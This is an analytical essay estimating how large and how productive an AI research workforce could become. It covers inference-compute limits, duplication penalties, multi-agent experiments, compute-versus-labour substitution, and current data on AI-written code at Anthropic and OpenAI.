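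An AI researcher would have to read much of that earlier work, and reading uses chips too. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes in its model of AI agents at work that they read 25,000 or even 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write. Chips that can write ten trillion tokens a day in short chats would write fewer when running agents like these. Failed attempts and checking use still more tokens. A commenter on Finnveden's post reported that a leading system on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, used a median of 2.6 million tokens per repair, which is five times Chan and colleagues' allowance for a whole day.

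Chan and colleagues also assume that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current systems. An analysis by Redwood Research gives this some support. It found that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months, and that the rate hardly changes without the models that cost too much relative to a human worker. Redwood warns, though, that AI may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Eth and Davidson describe a much worse case, in which the first AI able to do all AI research has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

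The remaining assumption is that all inference compute goes to research, although much of it currently serves paying customers. According to Epoch AI's 2025 article, about 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference. Dean's figure of 6% of total compute would be about a seventh of that share. He keeps it low to leave enough compute for experiments.

Suppose a researcher-day takes 100 times as many tokens as Chan and colleagues assume, and only a fifth of inference compute is available. The company would have 2 × 10¹² tokens a day and need 5 × 10⁷ for each researcher, so it could run 40,000 researchers instead of 20 million, a 500-fold reduction.

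| Tokens per researcher-day | All inference compute | One fifth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200 million | 40 million |
| 500,000 | 20 million | 4 million |
| 5 million | 2 million | 400,000 |
| 50 million | 200,000 | 40,000 |

The bottom row is pessimistic but not absurd, since a researcher-day would take at least about 50 million tokens if AI needed as much computation as a brain. Even so, 40,000 full-time researchers would be several times the combined staff of all the frontier companies in 2025.

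The figure of ten trillion tokens may also be out of date, because it comes from an estimate of OpenAI's hardware in 2025. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. At $10 per million tokens, the price that Epoch AI used for GPT-5, $40 billion would buy about 11 trillion tokens a day. This is a crude check, since the $40 billion also pays for training and the $10 is a retail price, but the result for Anthropic is of the same order of magnitude as the estimate for OpenAI.

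### Growth without new chips

A company can enlarge its AI workforce without buying any chips if each AI researcher needs less computation. Chan and colleagues cite research by Ben Cottier and others at Epoch AI on the price of reaching a fixed standard, such as GPT-4's performance on a mathematics test. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the standard. If the computation needed per researcher fell as quickly, the workforce would grow a hundredfold in about two years at the slowest rate and in about eight months at the fastest. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

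The growth would be slower on fixed hardware, because part of the fall in price comes from better chips and from sellers accepting lower profits. Eth and Davidson tried to isolate the contribution of software. They started from one estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled every eight months, and another that the cost of running them halved every 3.6 months. The second estimate included changes in hardware and profit margins. They chose a rate between the two, assuming that running efficiency doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year. A hundredfold increase would then take a little over three years.

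The rate also depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study of the cost of getting a correct answer from a model. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only about 3.2-fold a year on the harder competition problems of AIME 2024. If AI research is more like the competition problems, growth on fixed hardware could be near the bottom of the range.

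Even at a slow growth rate of fourfold a year, a workforce starting at the pessimistic estimate of 40,000 would reach 640,000 after two years and about 2.6 million after three, at the same level of ability and on the same chips.

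## How much research would a million AI researchers do?

A million AI researchers would almost certainly do much less than a million times the research of one. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic saw this on a small scale in February 2026, when 16 copies of the company's AI, Claude, wrote a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run). While the compiler was failing many separate tests, the work divided easily because each copy picked a different test. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was one giant task, so every copy hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes.

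Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, contrasts research with ordinary production. A manufacturer who doubles every input can make twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. But if a second research team repeats the first team's work, it produces a second copy of the same paper, which is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they do something different. Often they can't start until they have the result of an earlier step, and their findings still have to reach the colleagues who could use them.

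### The duplication penalty

Economists usually compress all of these losses into one exponent, λ (lambda), which measures the returns to parallel research:

speed of progress ∝ (number of researchers)^λ.

If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, and a company needs four times as many researchers to double its speed. A λ above 1, such as the 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' calculations, would mean that researchers make one another more productive.

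If a company replaced its 2,000 human researchers with 20 million AI researchers of the same ability and speed, its research workforce would grow 10,000-fold. Twenty million is Chan and colleagues' central estimate for one company.

| λ | Speed with 1 million | Speed with 20 million | Time for a year's progress with 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 times | 10,000 times | 53 minutes |
| 0.75 | 106 times | 1,000 times | 9 hours |
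| 0.5 | 22 times | 100 times | 4 days |
| 0.25 | 5 times | 10 times | 5 weeks |

The lower λ is, the less headcount matters. At λ = 0.25, a company with 40,000 AI researchers, the pessimistic figure reached earlier, would still do research about twice as fast as it did with 2,000 people. With 500 times as many AI researchers, or 20 million, it would be only ten times as fast as with 2,000 people.

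The top row is hard to believe, since a single training run at a leading company can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested these models only against growth of a few percent a year. The models imply that infinite labour would produce infinite progress in a finite time.

A toy example shows why λ probably falls as the workforce grows. Imagine that a field has 1,000 promising ideas and that each researcher picks one at random. A hundred researchers would test about 95 different ideas, a thousand would test about 632, and ten thousand would test practically all 1,000. Another ten thousand would add almost nothing. Real researchers talk to each other and would do better than chance, but they would still run out of ideas to test. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75 and makes a similar point about tasks. A growing AI workforce could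 start with the tasks that are easiest to divide, so later recruits would be left with tasks that are harder to divide.

### Faster researchers or more of them

A company could instead run each of its 2,000 researchers ten times faster. They wouldn't duplicate more of each other's work or have more colleagues to keep up with, so if research consisted only of thinking, it would go ten times as fast. Ten times as many researchers at normal speed would make it go 3.2 times as fast at λ = 0.5, or 1.8 times as fast at λ = 0.25.

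Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. If a researcher spends two weeks planning an experiment that then takes two weeks to run, the cycle lasts 28 days. Thinking ten times faster cuts the planning to 1.4 days, but the cycle still takes 15.4 days. Even if planning took no time, the cycle would take 14 days, so research would go only twice as fast.

This makes a large difference to forecasts. *AI 2027* describes a workforce equivalent to 50,000 coders working at 30 times human speed, or 1.5 million human-equivalents before counting longer hours. If this workforce is compared with 2,000 people of the same ability and λ = 0.5, a model that uses only the total gives a speed-up of √750, or about 27 times. A model that applies the penalty only to the number of workers gives 30 × √25, or 150 times. Both models leave out waiting time, which is one reason the scenario's own figure is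 only four times.

### A ceiling on parallel research

Trammell argued in July 2026 that λ is not enough, because parallel research has a ceiling at any given time. In the standard models each doubling of researchers may add less than a doubling of speed, but it always adds the same proportion, so a large enough workforce can go as fast as anyone likes. He thinks this is implausible. Where the ceiling lies depends on what he calls "parallelization technology", meaning whatever allows people or AIs to divide up research, carry out the parts, coordinate them and put the results together. Useful research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer:

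useful research effort = min(research inputs available, research inputs that can work in parallel).

The software that Anthropic has built for running teams of agents is parallelization technology, and a simulator that could test many changes to a factory at once would be too. Suppose the available tools allow 100,000 researchers to work usefully at once, and λ is 0.5 up to that point. A company that grew from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would then do research seven times as fast, rather than the 100 times it would reach without the limit. Adding another 20 million researchers would make no difference until the tools improved.

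Trammell argues that adding chips can't remove the ceiling, because no company could try everything at once. He gives the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters, each of which can only be 0 or 1. It has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and a structure large enough to store them all with today's technology would be too big for light to cross in the age of the universe. A company therefore has to choose its experiments, and it chooses better after seeing earlier results. Each experiment is also a series of computations that must run in order. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but finishing any one of them sooner takes a technical advance such as a faster chip. The cognitive work is another limit, because a million researchers need a million plans that don't overlap.

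What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as research inputs grow, the ceiling makes no difference and the conventional forecasts still hold. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without starting a self-reinforcing acceleration. For instance, AI software might go from doubling every year to doubling every four months, and then stay at that rate.

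It is hard to deny that some ceiling exists, but the argument doesn't establish how high it is. Trammell himself believes that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to organise them. If he is right, the historical record comes mostly from below the ceiling, so we can't use it to estimate the ceiling's height. Raising the ceiling is also a research problem, so the AI workforce would work on that too, though the same ceiling would limit that work.

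### Experiments with growing teams

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring how far each population gets in a fixed period. The period has to be fixed because progress also slows as the easy ideas run out, and that slowdown could be mistaken for the effect of crowding. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much they raise the ceiling on progress.

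Nobody appears to have published exactly this experiment by December 2026, but some experiments come close. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 100 copies of a fairly small model for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including machine learning, chip code and formal mathematics. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. When the agents worked alone, 20 achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. When they worked as one team with a shared forum, results improved with size at first, but on all four tasks where the researchers tried a team of 100, it did worse than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

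Wang and colleagues explain the results for independent agents with a simple formula. If attempts have an average score of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the best of N attempts will score roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln N).

By this formula, the best of 100 attempts is about 3 standard deviations above average and the best of 10,000 is about 4.3, so a hundredfold increase in agents adds only about 1.3 standard deviations. Working in a team raises μ. On a task of formalising a mathematical proof, the best of 100 lone agents scored 19 out of 100 and the best of ten teams scored 55. Team members also copy each other's ideas, which helps a small group but makes a large one converge on a single approach. These results look a lot like Trammell's ceiling, including the role of organisation, since the same 100 agents did better or worse depending on how the researchers arranged them. But the researchers ran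 the large teams only one to five times at each size, and agents in the largest teams saw only the newest and unread posts in the forum's index.

One of their results is evidence against the idea that faster agents are better than more agents. On a machine-learning task, an agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve, while two agents that shared notes for six hours gained 5.4 points. An agent that has run out of ideas gains little from more time, so running it faster wouldn't help much either.

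*AIRA_2* (2026) found something similar in AI research agents, where returns diminish with both the number of agents and time. It fits performance with a formula that multiplies the logarithm of the number of agents by the logarithm of time. The fit is close, but the researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns before they fitted it.

The evidence on training small language models, the problem Trammell suggested, is mixed and comes from small groups of agents. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four parallel agents did better than one on three out of four tasks, but brought no gain on the fourth, improving the training of a small language model. In *AutoScientists* (2026), by contrast, agents working on a closely related task formed three teams, for architecture, optimiser and training schedule, and found seven improvements of different kinds. So the work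 can be divided at least a few ways. Both results are weak evidence about how much a thousand agents would add, let alone a million.

The largest team so far worked on software. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), agents had six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch, with no manager and no internet. On the document converter pandoc, one agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 agents reached 55%. The times are more useful for estimating λ, which describes how speed grows with the number of agents. Eight agents first passed 30% of the tests at the 90-minute check, 32 agents at the 60-minute check, and 128 agents at the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which gives a λ of roughly 0.4. The true figure may be higher, because the agents started one by one and only about 60 of the 128 were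 running after half an hour. The estimate also comes from a single program, and rebuilding software that anyone can run and check is easier to divide than research.

### Do copies make good colleagues?

AI researchers have some advantages over humans as a team. New copies can start with the same knowledge and notes, so they don't need months of training, and they can exchange code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. He adds that AI researchers, unlike human ones, presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Every copy of a company's best AI researcher is also as good as the original, while a company that hires thousands of people has to settle for less talented recruits as it grows.

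But every copy also has the original's blind spots. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, the company asked a swarm of agents to work together and each build something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other throughout but still ran into similar failures.

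Standard statistics shows how much this matters for judgement. If N researchers each estimate how promising an idea is, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent researchers. With a correlation of just 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent judges, and adding more copies can never get past ten. The formula doesn't apply to work such as writing separate pieces of code, where copies with the same opinions can still do different things.

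Agents also don't reliably combine what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. Every agent had the facts that favoured the wrong option, but each had only some of the facts that favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models tested did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Shared logs should therefore help a great deal if each agent reads the entries that matter, but a million researchers would write far more than any one of them could read.

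Trammell expects the copies' shared blind spots to be temporary, because neural networks are much easier to reshape than brains. Developers could train copies differently, or let them keep learning from different work, until an AI team is more varied than a human one. That seems plausible, but copies that have learned different things no longer share all their knowledge, which was one of the advantages of using copies.

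Coordination, at least, seems to be improving. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game and measured the share of their proposed code changes that made it into the finished program. For two older models, the share fell steeply as the swarm grew. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because they hardly touched each other's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes, though all the models produced bad games.

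### A slow, a normal and an automated company

The experiments involve at most about a thousand agents, but forecasts have to cover far larger and faster workforces. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, asks how much a company would lose if its researchers became fewer, slower and less able. He uses the answer to estimate how much it would gain from having more researchers who were faster and more able.

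| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a leading AI company | What such a company could get by hiring fast | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip time | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

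Working time stands for speed of thought. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose 200,000 AI researchers think 50 times faster than people and so experience 50 years of work in one calendar year. The number of chips varies only to keep total computation equal across the three companies, and Greenblatt asks readers to ignore any practical benefit of running chips for longer. He also assumes that developers have overcome the lack of diversity among AI copies.

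Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp does. AutomatedCorp differs from NormalCorp about as much as NormalCorp differs from SlowCorp, so it should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain what is special about the speed and number of researchers that AI companies have now. Greenblatt says that aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people could make the same comparison, with the ordinary human pace as the accelerated case.

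He allows for the duplication penalty by having SlowCorp lose only a factor of five in staff while AutomatedCorp gains a factor of 50. This amounts to an exponent of 0.7 for the smaller change and 0.3 for the larger. Both 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are a little over 3, so the two steps are about equal. Multiplying by the 50-fold difference in speed would give about 160 for each step, before counting quality. His guess is 20, so he already assumes that most of the possible gain is lost.

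Several commenters thought the two steps were less alike than they look. One pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and that nobody today would know what to do with that many. SlowCorp would do badly partly because it would be using methods that AI companies have adapted to the present ratio of people to chips. A company that had always had so few researchers would have automated more of its testing and learned to finish training runs in a day. This is a good objection, because it means that SlowCorp's failure exaggerates the value of labour. But the commenter didn't know how well the better-adapted company would do, and without that number the comparison doesn't yield an estimate. Another commenter objected that the scarce resource may be experiments close to the size of the largest models, which extra labour can't supply.

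One reader suggested that 1,000 AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and favoured an estimated speed-up of 10 times rather than 20. The reply was that even if research speed grows only with the number of workers to the power of 0.4, about the most pessimistic exponent in the literature, 50 times as many workers would make research about five times faster. AutomatedCorp's researchers are also 50 times faster, so most of its advantage does not depend on headcount.

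The argument therefore depends mainly on how valuable fast thinking is, and another commenter doubted that it is that valuable. Thinking longer about an experiment's design may help little, because researchers acquire research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments to pursue, mostly by running experiments and seeing what happens. AutomatedCorp's researchers would have 50 years to think, but only as much computing power for experiments as NormalCorp uses in one year.

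## Can more researchers speed up AI progress without more computing power?

Any large AI workforce could run short of computing power for experiments, because researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 experiments a week and its human researchers propose 1,500. If it adds a million AI researchers but no chips, it will have far more proposals but still run 1,000 experiments a week. The AI researchers can help choose and design those experiments, but the rest of their ideas will have to wait.

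Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds a second stage to this objection. Even if better experiments made progress much faster for a while, the easier discoveries would run out, and each new one would take more experiments than the last. With a fixed number of chips, progress would then slow again.

### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if more of one is little use without more of the other, and substitutes if one can replace the other. In furniture delivery, drivers and vans are complements, so a company with ten vans gains little from hiring a hundred more drivers. If the company delivers letters instead, the new staff can go on foot, so people can substitute for vans.

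Economists describe the whole range between these cases with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For experiment compute K and research labour L, it is

research effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

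The table shows research speed, relative to today's, when labour grows and compute stays fixed. The figures use equal weights and leave out the duplication penalty λ.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 15 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | No ceiling |
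| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times | No ceiling |

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily labour can replace compute. If it is below 1 and compute is fixed, research has a maximum speed that no number of AI researchers can exceed. If it is exactly 1, there is no maximum, but each doubling of labour raises the speed by only 41%. If it is above 1, labour can largely replace compute, and an abundant AI workforce could speed up research almost without limit.

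Forethought puts economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in other industries at roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit AI progress to between 2 and 100 times its present speed. But in those studies the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, whereas replacing 2,000 researchers with a million would change it by a factor of 500. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies have had time to redesign their methods around the cheaper input, and fast-thinking AI might do that in weeks. Forethought's own best guess is between 0.83 and 1. This is largely because, after conversations with AI researchers, it judges a maximum speed of less than ten times today's to be implausible.

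### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI companies themselves. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek, and end in 2024 for all four. They reasoned that a company will shift towards whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, and that the size of the shift reveals σ. They therefore compared changes in compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the rental price of chips.

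The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour depends on how the input that researchers work with is defined. If that input is raw computation, the elasticity is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. If it is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

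A simplified example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. That response is much more than proportional, and the elasticity is 2. Now suppose that the company's largest training run also grew 100-fold, and that an experiment is informative only if it is a fixed fraction of that size. Each experiment then costs ten times as much relative to wages, but each researcher still runs the same number, so the elasticity is 0.

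The disagreement therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs, the largest that companies carry out. Whitfill and Wu note that if raw computation were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it changed it enormously. That counts against the first version, but the second depends more heavily on a weak assumption. They had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes in advance the number of frontier-sized experiments, which is one of the second version's two inputs. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result.

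The rest of the data are rough too. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The two versions still gave very different estimates when Whitfill and Wu used only DeepMind, where the wage data are best (2.30 against −0.01). But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, but it is now below 1, although its margin of error includes 1.

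Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude that if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, limited compute would prevent software alone from producing a self-reinforcing acceleration. They add that nobody yet knows whether this is the case. In a note on the Cunningham paper, METR (2026) says the evidence for a bottleneck in experiments, or in anything else, is not overwhelming.

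Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could get better evidence by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected little from either alone but a great deal from both together, that would suggest that researchers and compute are complements.

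### What AI researchers expect

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews conducted in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that a company had replaced every employee with 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips. The researchers were then asked how long various amounts of progress would take.

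| Researcher | Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years' progress in 4 or 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years' progress in 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years' progress in 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years' progress in 3 or 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
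| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1 year | 3 times |
| 5 | 10 years' progress in 1 or 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times, although Researcher 1's lowest figure is slightly below 2. Most of the five researchers said the main bottleneck was the time experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, 900 times the labour would give a 30-fold speed-up under the CES formula. All of the estimates are lower, which is consistent with labour and compute being complements, but duplicated work and poor coordination could also explain the shortfall. The interviewers found the five researchers through their own professional networks. The researchers stressed how uncertain they were, and they made their guesses before coding agents came into wide use.

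### Ways around the queue

A company could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. If experiments a thousandth of the size of a frontier run were good enough, a company could test 1,000 ideas with the computing power needed for one frontier run. Researcher 3 thought that using small experiments wherever possible would make experimental work ten times faster, while Researcher 1 put the gain at 5%.

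But some ideas work only at large scale. One interviewee gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that better algorithms raised training efficiency by about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Small experiments would probably have undervalued some of the most important ideas. A fixed thousandfold saving is also a one-time gain. If frontier runs keep growing, AI researchers will have to learn to extrapolate from experiments that are an ever smaller fraction of their size.

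Experiments also need less computation as software improves. When a new algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can train twice as many such models. Forethought argues that this removes the basis of the objection, which treats the computing available for research as fixed when it is effectively growing. But the company can also use the algorithm to make its next flagship model better. If the models used in experiments have to improve along with the flagship, each experiment takes as much computation as before, and Whitfill and Wu show that the gain cancels out.

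Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably. Forethought argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if those experiments were the bottleneck, and it sees no sign of a slowdown. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the objection that computing power limits progress. It is weaker evidence about any one company, since a few leading companies could have bought enough chips to maintain their own number of experiments while the worldwide number fell.

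Choosing better experiments would produce more improvements with the same computing power. If one experiment in 20 now leads to an improvement and AI researchers raised that to one in four, a company would make five times as many improvements with the same chips. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers compared a company whose staff were all as good as its best employee with one whose staff were all as good as its median employee. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast at the first company. The gain from choosing well is limited, though, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. One interviewee thought that many human researchers already choose well and that noisy results prevent anyone from choosing much better.

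Other improvements need hardly any experiments. Interviewees mentioned better prompts and better scaffolding, which is the software around a model that helps it use tools and organise long tasks. Forethought argues that the objection holds only if the bottleneck blocks every route to better AI. This argument is strong if at least one open route can produce large enough gains, but some routes offer only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out a calculation on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50% efficiency, even a million researchers can only double its efficiency.

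### Dividing the chips

In the interviewers' scenario, the AI workers had their own chips. In a real company, they would have to share chips with the experiments, so adding AI workers without buying more chips means running fewer experiments.

Suppose a company has 100,000 research chips and no human researchers, and each AI researcher needs one chip to run. The table shows how much research the company does under each split of the chips between researchers and experiments, as a percentage of the most it could do. The third column assumes an elasticity of 1 with equal weights, so research is proportional to the square root of researchers × experiment chips. The last column assumes perfect complements, with each researcher needing four chips' worth of experiments to stay busy.

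| Chips for researchers | Chips for experiments | Elasticity of 1 | Perfect complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 60% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 80% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 90,000 | 10,000 | 60% | 13% |

With perfect complements, a company that ran 90,000 researchers would have enough experiments for only 2,500 of them. If better software let each chip run two researchers, the company could do 41% more research at an elasticity of 1. With perfect complements it would gain only 11%, because it could run about 22,000 researchers instead of 20,000 before experiments ran short. Even if AI researchers needed no chips, the gain with perfect complements would be only 25%.

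Cunningham and colleagues show how to use a company's budget to estimate how much more research effort it would get from adding AI researchers. If the company divides its spending to get the most research for its money, increasing any input by 1% raises research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of spending. A company that spends 10% of its research budget on running AI researchers would therefore get about 0.1% more research effort from 1% more of them. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share at any company.

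OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute used to run coding models in-house grew 100-fold in six months. Since the share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher there was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. At $2 per chip-hour, $600 would rent about a dozen chips for 24 hours.

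So far, this doesn't seem to have crowded out experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's supply of compute had also grown a lot, so the record doesn't show what would happen with a fixed number of chips. OpenAI expects that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

OpenAI's researchers seem to have plenty of uses for spare chips. In August, new security restrictions on the company's Astra models cut the chips allocated to certain kinds of training and experiments on those models by 59% in a week. Work on other models expanded that week, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

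## How much AI research does AI do now?

AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, but this has not made their models improve several times faster. The table shows four measures of AI's part in AI R&D at Anthropic, which are easy to confuse with one another.

| Measure | Figure for Anthropic | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that AI wrote | More than 80% | May 2026 |
| Code per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level | April to June 2026 |
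| Share of R&D work that AI did with only high-level supervision | 26% | August 2026 |
| Speed at which its models improve | About twice the earlier rate | October 2026 |

An engineer who used to write one program a week might now have an AI agent write eight. AI writes all of the code, and the engineer's output is eight times higher. But the engineer still chooses, corrects and approves every program, so the agent does none of the work autonomously. If seven of the eight programs are conveniences that the team could have done without, the company won't release its next model any sooner.

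### Share of code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Other companies have described their use of AI more vaguely. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance. Google reports using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas.

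The 80% figure doesn't measure how much human work AI has replaced, because the total amount of code has grown. Engineers now merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024, so seven of every eight lines are beyond what they would have merged at the old rate. If Claude's share were exactly 80%, the engineers' own 20% would be 1.6 times all the code they merged per day in 2024.

Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026, though not all agreed. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of Claude Code sessions succeeded in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session succeeded, so this figure depends partly on how well Claude can assess work like its own.

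Slightly earlier outside evidence is less favourable. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study of AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's software-repair tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes.

Counting lines of code also misses some of AI's most useful work. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time and traced the fault to a single obscure debugging flag, so the fix would add almost nothing to a line count. The work took about two hours, when it would normally take two to three days.

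### Output per person

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In March 2026 the company asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, compared with no AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

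In informal Slack polls by October, Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally faster. In May 2026 METR had raised similar doubts about another Anthropic staff survey, citing its small sample, its coarse questions and their framing.

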